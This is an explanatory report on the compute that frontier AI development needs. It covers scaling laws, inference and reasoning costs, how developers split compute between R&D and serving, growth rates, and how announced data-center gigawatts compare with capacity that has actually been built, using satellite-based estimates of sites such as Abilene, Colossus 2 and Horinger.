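Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularized these curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test with about the same compute. The worked example uses their rule of thumb of about 20 tokens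 per parameter.

Developers no longer follow that rule closely, because it minimizes the computing needed to train a model and ignores the computing needed to run it. A smaller model needs less computing each time someone uses it, so a company with many customers will train it for longer than the rule advises. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Many newer models also activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so N in C = 6ND should be 37 billion. Using the total parameter count for such models can overstate their training compute many times over.

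Training also has later stages that these formulas do not describe. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this to teach models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. The 6ND rule undercounts the computing involved, because the model must generate every attempt, including the failures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also assumes that reinforcement learning gets much less computing out of each chip than the first stage of training does.

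The shift interrupted the growth of training runs. OpenAI had used about 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation as for the one before, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was the better model. Epoch expected growth to resume with GPT-6, since companies had far more compute than their training runs were using.

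### Users, reasoning and AI researchers

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes a 500-token answer therefore does 10^14 operations, the figure Ostrovsky gives for a typical response. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, the answer takes about 100 times as many operations.

In a hypothetical example, a company has a billion users who each ask for ten ordinary answers a week. A year of service takes 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the training run above. If one answer in ten involves long reasoning, the same number of users requires 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year, which is eleven times as much and nearly five times the training run. In late 2025 OpenAI found that companies were using 320 times as many reasoning tokens as a year earlier, according to the newsletter The Neuron. That multiple is a poor guide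 to future growth, because reasoning models had barely existed at the start of the period.

Agents add to this because they work through many steps for each request. R&D World cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that inference on a very large model will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025, while agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. At those rates, an agent's task in 2030 could cost between half and three times as much as a chatbot's task did in 2025.

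AI companies are also among the heaviest users of their own agents. OpenAI's November report, *The jagged frontier*, put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from more than $600 in August. According to OpenAI, the top tenth already used more than $7,000 a day in August, when agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

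Although these sums are large for one employee, they add up to a small share of OpenAI's compute budget. A thousand researchers at $2,400 a day would use about $600 million of AI in a year of 250 workdays, roughly 1 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The true share could be several times higher, because heavy users pull the average well above the median, or lower, because list prices include a profit margin. Growth matters more than the current level. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October that this spending was doubling roughly every month. Seven more doublings from 1 percent would exceed the whole 2026 budget, so either the growth slows soon or AI research becomes a main use of OpenAI's computers.

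The agents' experiments need compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If agents quadruple effective labor, progress speeds up 2.1 times with compute fixed and fourfold if compute also quadruples. Better agents therefore give a company more reason to buy computers, since otherwise the agents produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. OpenAI likewise calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main result does not depend on this exact equation. After accounting for the growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, while METR estimates about 80 percent.

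### How fast compute is growing

The growth rate of AI compute ranges from 2.5 to 5 times a year, depending on what is measured. Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, and the company figures come from Epoch AI's other estimates.

| What is growing | Rate per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5 times | Since 2020 |
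| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times | Recent trend |
| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4 times | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | 2023 to 2026 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |

Chip sales are the better guide to how many data centers the world will build. Over four years, growth of 5 times a year multiplies a quantity by 625, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 39. A forecast of a region's electricity demand that uses the 5-times rate will be far too high. Even the 2.5-times rate overstates the growth in power demand, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

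The fivefold trend is less certain for the last two years than for earlier years. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 times, but the largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's, from 2025. Companies have published little about their closed models since then.

Part of the growth in computing has come from longer training. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, a developer who wants to maintain fivefold growth will need more chips or faster ones.

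### How much of the need comes from the AGI goal

In 2019 OpenAI considered building a product to cover its computing costs but wrote, in an announcement quoted by Willison, that this "would mean changing our focus". By 2025 it was using about half of its compute to serve products. The split of compute between research and development (R&D) and inference is the best available evidence of what the computers are for.

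| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final training runs as a share of R&D | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | No estimate | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | No estimate | Epoch AI |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not compared | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
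| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not compared | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |

Anthropic has since shifted further toward research. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small share of the computing in every case. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, about 50 of every 100 chips it used were serving users, 5 were doing final training runs, and 45 were running experiments, generating training data or training models that were never released. When DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final run at about $5.6 million, many news reports treated that as the whole cost of the model, although DeepSeek had excluded its earlier research. At the ratios in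 the table, a $5.6 million run would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute.

The estimates have wide margins of error. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from investor documents that reporters saw before the year ended. The figures leave out the computers that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so they understate inference. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu had to guess the size of one video model that made up about 40 percent of the training total. Without that model family, the company's share falls to about 12 percent. All the shares measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the computation performed is probably higher.

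The AGI goal can explain at most the share of computing that a company uses for R&D, which was about half for OpenAI in 2025 and is higher for Anthropic. The goal's actual share must be smaller, because a company that only wanted to sell a good coding assistant would still have to run experiments to keep up with its competitors. No company has published how much computing it would cut if it gave up on AGI, so the difference is unknown. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI improves AI. If the company is right, the same experiments serve both the AGI goal and sales, which makes the two harder to separate.

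Customers' payments for inference fund research, so the companies could argue that inference serves the goal too, but a data center that serves customers is not itself doing research. A county official can ask what share of a site the tenant expects to use for inference and whether that share is a commitment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. Its first snapshot, for one week in July, attributed about 12 percent of R&D compute to AI-driven research and 6 percent to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

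Many AI data centers are not used by frontier developers. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran other companies' models and systems such as those that choose which advertisements and videos people see. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, frontier R&D used less than a quarter of the world total, or somewhat more if they divided it as Anthropic did. The need to develop AGI is therefore a poor explanation for the average AI data center in 2025, though it may explain a particular campus.

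### Could better methods replace the computers?

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the 35-day run in the worked example would take about 12 days a year later. Software and chip design have also improved inference. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

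The companies reply that they use the computing they save to build better models. The record supports this, since training compute grew fivefold a year while these savings were accumulating. Finding some of the savings also takes a lot of computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that, among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. But Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 on no more than eight H100s, so a shortage of computers would not have stopped progress.

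As methods become more efficient, the compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of ability should fall every year, so a plan for 2030 based on the methods of 2026 overestimates it. Efficiency doesn't weaken a company's claim that it needs the compute to stay ahead, because its rivals have the same methods.

### Do cheaper followers disprove the need?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the abilities of closed ones within months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much on R&D compute in the year to mid-2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. The periods differ, and Z.ai has presumably spent more since, but the gap in spending looks much wider than the gap in ability.

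Followers save money partly by learning from leaders. They can read published research, skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers save this way, they should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of their R&D compute for final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is nearly the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

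The followers' record is good evidence that matching a known result takes far less compute than producing it first. No one has tested whether they could have got as far without the leaders. Investors have reason to worry about the leaders' profits, because an advantage that costs billions may last half a year. For residents near a new campus, the claim that AI of this quality requires the campus will probably be false within a year of its opening, even if the company did need it to be first.

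### Will scaling reach AGI at all?

Many researchers have doubted that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought this was unlikely or very unlikely. Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI and later left to start a rival company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research.

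Progress since then has weakened the doubters' case. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. These results came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as larger models, so they don't show that bigger training runs alone are enough. The companies' budgets suggest that they don't believe bigger runs are enough either, since OpenAI spent nine-tenths of its R&D compute on something other than final training runs. Sutskever's age of research still needs large computers, so his position is a weaker argument against data centers than people sometimes suppose.

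Training text could also run short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at around 3 × 10^14 tokens, 15 times what the worked example uses. If compute grows fivefold a year and data keeps pace with model size, the data requirement grows about 2.2 times a year and reaches the whole stock in a little over three years. Developers can respond by training on model-written text and by using reinforcement learning, in which models learn from practice problems instead of existing text. Both take extra compute, so a shortage of text could increase the demand for data centers.

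Money and factories also limit how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. They would then hold about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. AI could still progress after that point, because chips and methods would keep improving. But a company that expects to reach AGI in the 2030s cannot assume that its compute will keep growing as it did in 2024 and 2025.

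## From announced gigawatts to working data centers

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of 10 GW of AI computing capacity in the United States, well ahead of its 2029 target. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that this was contracted capacity. OpenAI's flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, was then operating at about 0.3 GW. Checking such a claim means finding out whether the number counts contracted or operating capacity, and how much has been built.

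### What the number counts

A data center's size in megawatts depends on whether the figure covers only the AI servers, all the computing equipment, or the whole site. SpaceX's prospectus lists the "compute power" of Colossus 2, its site in Memphis, Tennessee, in batches that add up to about 830 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, this is the power that the AI servers use. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for the other computing equipment, which brings the IT power to 946 MW. To include cooling and the rest of the site, it multiplies the IT power by 1.4, the ratio it assumes for companies other than the biggest cloud firms. By this estimate, Colossus 2 could draw about 1.3 GW at its peak.

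Which site is the largest also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts Amazon's Indiana campus at 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents to the Amazon campus's 0.82 million, because its Nvidia chips do more work per watt than Amazon's Trainium2. A claim to be the largest also needs a date, because the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

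Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a pair of B200 GPUs on one module, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that companies usually mean 50,000. H100-equivalents avoid that problem but compare only peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and cautions against relying on speed alone. A chip with too little memory or slow links to other chips will do less than its rating suggests.

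### Converting a gigawatt into chips

Each building at Abilene holds 50,000 Nvidia GPUs and needs 103 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is 2.06 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment around it. At that rate,

1 GW of IT power ÷ 2.06 kW = 485,000 GPUs.

Each of these GPUs counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the gigawatt supports 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a combined peak of 2.4 × 10^21 eight-bit operations per second. Real workloads run far below that peak. At a fifth of the peak, roughly the speed assumed in the earlier training example, the gigawatt of GPUs would finish that example's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run in just under three days.

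If the gigawatt is power for the whole site, some of it goes to cooling and other overhead. An Abilene building needs about 147 MW in total, or 1.43 times its IT power. At that ratio, 1 GW for the site leaves 0.70 GW for the computers, enough for 340,000 GPUs.

Other chips give other answers:

| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1.24 million |
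| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1.18 million |
| Google's Omaha site | Several generations of TPU | 0.84 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 0.79 million |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, as planned for 2028 | Mostly chips not yet installed | 2.0 million |

The Omaha ratio comes from the totals in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the Wisconsin ratio from the projection in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The computers already running at Fairwater provide 1.2 million per gigawatt, so Epoch AI expects the later ones to do nearly twice as much with the same power. Converting a plan for 2028 using earlier chips would therefore give a figure that is far too low.

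### How much of it exists

A project usually passes through five stages, though they can overlap. Builders sometimes clear land before the lenders have committed, for instance.

| Stage | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A press release | The 10 GW promised for Stargate in January 2025 |
| Contracted | A signed lease or supply contract | The 10 GW OpenAI reported in April 2026 |
| Financed | Loans that have closed, or money investors must provide | A condition that the Ohio campus had still to meet in August 2026 |
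| Under construction | Permits, plus cleared land or steel in satellite images | Stargate's site in Milam County, Texas |
| Operating | The owner's statement of megawatts running, or outside signs such as moving cooling fans | 618 MW at Abilene in September 2026 |

Reports that a data center is "operational" need to state how much capacity is running. *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (DataCenterNews, 2025) reported that Amazon's New Carlisle campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, and gave its planned size as 30 buildings and 2.2 GW. Epoch AI's timeline shows seven buildings running that month with 398 MW of IT power, about a fifth of what Epoch AI now expects when the campus is finished. Amazon's statement may have been true of the computers it had installed for Anthropic, but construction of the campus still had several years to go.

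Long-term totals cause a similar error in demand forecasts. Uptime Institute, a data center advisory group, expects five announced campuses in Wisconsin to draw 3.15 GW by 2028 and 8.05 GW in the long run. Those figures equal 18 percent and 47 percent of the state's 2025 peak demand of 17.1 GW. Developers trying to impress investors and opponents trying to alarm voters both have a reason to quote the larger figure, which depends on buildings that may never be started.

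### Stargate, from promise to machines

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a commitment of $500 billion and 10 GW. By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) had reported nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It expected to secure the full amount by the end of that year, but reaching 10 GW took four months longer, which was still years ahead of the original target.

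The sources of the 10 GW had also changed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, 3 GW came from contracts signed in the 90 days before the announcement, including 2 GW from Amazon. Amazon was not one of the partners in January 2025. Bloomberg Law observed that Stargate had become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data center plans, so meeting the goal does not show that the original venture built or financed what it promised.

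Epoch AI surveyed the seven US sites in April 2026 and found some activity at all of them.

| Site | Planned facility power | Latest state found |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026; the last two probably running since November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Roof going onto the first building in April |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundation work in February |
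| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing on the first building in March |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in February |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land in February |

In September 2025, OpenAI said that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026 and that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Epoch AI saw no large data center under construction at Lordstown, where SoftBank's main project is a server factory, and does not expect the Milam County site to be complete until late 2028.

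It can be hard to tell when capacity came online, even at a well-documented site such as Abilene. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's facility power at 0.6 GW, assuming that four buildings were running. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which fits two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* corrects the estimate to about 300 MW for the whole site, half the original figure. An updated copy of the April survey includes the new number but still describes four of the eight buildings as already operating.

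Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to the customer. It gave no date for the other two. Because Oracle owns the chips, Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that they are installed and ready, so 618 MW can be treated as confirmed. The current figure of 824 MW, which covers all eight buildings, is likely but less certain because it relies on an estimate of when Building 8 would start. In March, Building 8 looked the way Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed that it would need another seven months, as it then thought Building 3 had. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's start to late May, which makes the gap eight months and would put Building 8's start in late November.

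Abilene is only one campus, so critics would understate how much of the computing existed in April if they divided its 0.3 GW by OpenAI's national total of 10 GW and concluded that it was 3 percent. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's data centers, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet was already drawing 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

Some plans have shrunk. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had rejected an expansion in Texas, paused a project in the UK because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway. The Texas expansion would have raised the Abilene site's capacity to 2.1 GW. OpenAI moved the planned capacity to other locations, and Microsoft then joined the same developer, Crusoe, to build a 900 MW site next door. Epoch AI projected in June that Microsoft's first computers would be running there in September 2027.

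### The Pike County campus in Ohio

OpenAI's largest single plan is for a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026 it announced a 20-year lease there for about 8 GW of IT power (OpenAI, 2026). The headline of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) applies the 10 GW figure to the campus, but the article applies it to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site. The two figures are consistent, because at Epoch AI's usual ratios a site with 8 GW of computers would need 9.6 to 11.2 GW in total.

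In the same announcement, OpenAI gave no completion date for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, for which Nvidia will provide credit support, but said it expects the first 800 MW in 2028. That phase would mostly use the local utility's existing equipment, while everything after it needs new power plants and transmission lines. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* traces the 800 MW phase and its 2028 date to the plan announced in March, so the schedule for that phase did not slip between March and August.

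The later schedule is much more demanding. If 800 MW is running at the end of 2028 and all 8 GW at the end of 2032, the builders must add

(8.0 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = 1.8 GW of IT power a year.

That is more than two campuses the size of Abilene every year for four years. Abilene took about 29 months from the first land clearing to its estimated completion. The finished Ohio campus would have more than half the combined IT power of all 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026.

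The lease makes the campus contracted, but OpenAI wrote that development would depend on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, so the 8 GW is an upper limit on what it may eventually rent, not capacity that anyone has already paid for. In November, the campus was also missing from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, where it would have been more than three times the size of the largest plan listed. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. Its coverage has gaps, so the omission is weak evidence that the project was still at an early stage.

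The 800 MW figure is the most useful one for a reporter in Ohio because its date is close enough to check. Land clearing at Abilene started 16 months before the first building began operating, so a site meant to open in 2028 should have visible foundations and steel during 2027.

### The largest sites of the other companies

The table lists each company's largest planned site, according to Epoch AI's estimates from June to November 2026. Anthropic's entry is the largest site planned for its use, because Amazon owns the machines.

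| Company | Site | Operating | Planned total | Expected | State of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fairwater, Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | Mid-2028 | Later buildings to come |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | Early 2028 | 14 buildings at an early stage |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | None as of June | 1,632 MW | 2028 | Under construction |
| SpaceX | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | Early 2027 | Third building half roofed in June |
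| Google | Goodnight, Texas | 0.25 million H100-equivalents, expected by August | 2.0 million H100-equivalents | Late 2027 | Under construction |

The megawatt figures are for IT power. Google's plans look small here partly because it spreads its computing across many sites. In its June list, Epoch AI links 17 sites to Google, many with less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Meta also has a large site already in operation, Prometheus in Ohio, listed at 676 MW in one edition of Epoch AI's overview.

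That edition also lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would make it the largest site by power as well as by computing. The estimates change often, so any quoted figure needs a date.

Some apparent changes in power forecasts come only from a difference in what is measured. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) forecast 3.3 GW for Fairwater by late 2027, apparently for the whole site. The current forecast of 2.263 GW by mid-2028 is about a third lower, but it covers only IT power. Adding 20 to 40 percent for overhead brings it to between 2.7 and 3.2 GW, so the plan may have shrunk by very little. Either way, the forecast date has moved back by about half a year.

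The March 2028 date for New Carlisle is somewhat doubtful. Epoch AI calculated it by adding 22 months to May 2026, when it says foundations were visible at the last 14 buildings. But its own entry for June 3 describes the same land as bare, with no foundations. If the June entry is right, the 22 months should be counted from a later date, and the machines will start later than March 2028.

### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

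Companies seldom publish the power of a working site, so outside estimates are important. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers make them. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite searches, then look for rows of backup generators, a substation and cooling equipment, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Permits give the number of buildings and generators. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly below that demand.

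Cooling equipment is the main clue to size, since it has to match the heat from the computers. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate how much heat each can remove from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At one Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building specifies a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry rule, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts... per cooling-tower ton, so the permitted flow implies

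144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

Most checks are less exact. The model's estimates have ranged from 77 to 118 percent of the values derived from other evidence, such as chip counts. Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those data, so its estimates for new sites could be less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 1,000 MW, the true figure is probably between about 710 and 1,400 MW. With margins that wide, nobody can be sure that New Carlisle has more capacity than Colossus 2 or Abilene.

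Epoch AI's power estimates are more reliable when it knows how many chips a site has, because it can multiply that number by the power each chip needs. Having several kinds of evidence also helps. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The method has failed in several cases. At Fairwater the researchers mistook dry cooling fans for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which they recognized as unrealistic. They cannot apply the cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. In April 2026 they cut their forecast for Meta's Prometheus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents after an industry expert told them that some of the buildings were used for other work. The factor of 1.4 also doesn't cover mistakes about timing, such as the one at Abilene that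 spring.

Other people can repeat some of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells access to its own model. A resident with a camera and the air permit can at least count the generators and check whether the fans are running.

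In late November 2026, the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks had 15.1 GW of IT power, or 19.6 GW with overhead. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. If other sites use the same power per unit of compute, the world has about 33 GW of IT power for AI, and the 90 percent interval implies a range of 19 to 50 GW.

### China's Horinger site and Colossus 2

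In November 2026, Cottier and Bye compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the American leader, Colossus 2, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They estimated that Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing. They used the cooling model to estimate the buildings' power and records of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside. In one satellite image, colored ghosting around the cooling fans showed that they were spinning.

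Horinger is behind in power and also gets less computing from each watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its operating IT power at 170 MW, which is 18 percent of Colossus 2's. Each megawatt there supports about 480 H100-equivalents, against 1,180 in Memphis, or 41 percent as many. Multiplying the two gives

0.18 × 0.41 ≈ 0.07.

Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3 to 13 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2, and uncertainty in that estimate would widen the range.

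They also give a figure of 286 MW for Horinger, which is the capacity that the cooling equipment in four buildings could support, though one of the buildings was not yet running. Epoch AI reduces such capacities by about a quarter because only 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly full, so it expects 216 MW when the fourth building opens.

The 7 percent compares two sites, so it is a poor measure of the national gap. At least two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the US has many more large ones. Chip supply is a better guide. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028, but also expects Nvidia to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. Together those figures imply that the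 chips Huawei makes in 2028 would provide about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. China can still buy or rent some foreign chips, so its total computing power may not be that far behind.

Chinese announcements need the same checks as American ones. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) described the Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia as completed, in operation and the world's largest single AI computing facility, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who toured the campus in September, reported in *We Visited China’s Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026) that the plan was for up to 800 MW of IT power. The builders had delivered a first phase of 120 MW, and the rest was still under construction. The visitors were still impressed that the first phase had taken less than a year and cost a fifth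 of what it would have in the US.

### How one site becomes four

Companies with different roles at a data center can all truthfully report its capacity. At Abilene, OpenAI uses the computing, Oracle owns the chips, Crusoe built the campus and Nvidia supplied about 400,000 GPUs. If each included the site's 824 MW in its own total, adding up their announcements would give 3.3 GW for the site.

The overlap can be harder to see when rivals share machines. SpaceX owns Colossus 2 but shares it with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and outsiders don't know how much each one uses. Adding SpaceX's sites to Anthropic's would count some computers twice. Microsoft and OpenAI probably share Fairwater in the same way.

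This makes a company's total less certain than the size of any one site. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could put it well behind OpenAI or ahead of it. The range is wide because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI then. If Epoch AI's June forecasts held, three Amazon sites would have given Anthropic about 1.5 million H100-equivalents by October 2026, not counting its share of SpaceX's machines.

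Investment ties between companies can make one project look like several independent commitments. In January 2026, OpenAI leased 1.2 GW of data center capacity in Milam County from SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and SoftBank also invested $500 million each in SB Energy, which SoftBank already controlled, and SB Energy agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI. All three deals were in one announcement, but they could appear as separate items in the three companies' accounts.

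The safest way to add up capacity is to choose one role and use it throughout. Estimates of electricity demand should count each physical site once, whoever uses it, while comparisons of frontier developers should count the computing each one uses and give a range for shared sites. Names also need checking, because developers and tenants often use different ones for the same site. Project Jupiter, Stargate New Mexico and the Doña Ana County campus are the same four buildings.

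## Where the electricity comes from

AI developers have told the US government that the country is not building enough power capacity for their chips. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* estimated that AI in the US would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. Anthropic expected a single training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies each needing something similar, frontier training alone would take 20 to 25 GW. In February 2026, Anthropic repeated the 50 GW figure but replaced the 2028 date with "over the next several years", which makes the estimate harder to check.

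In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year (Lehane, 2025). The target covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI. Lehane contrasts the 51 GW that the US added in 2024 with China's 429 GW.

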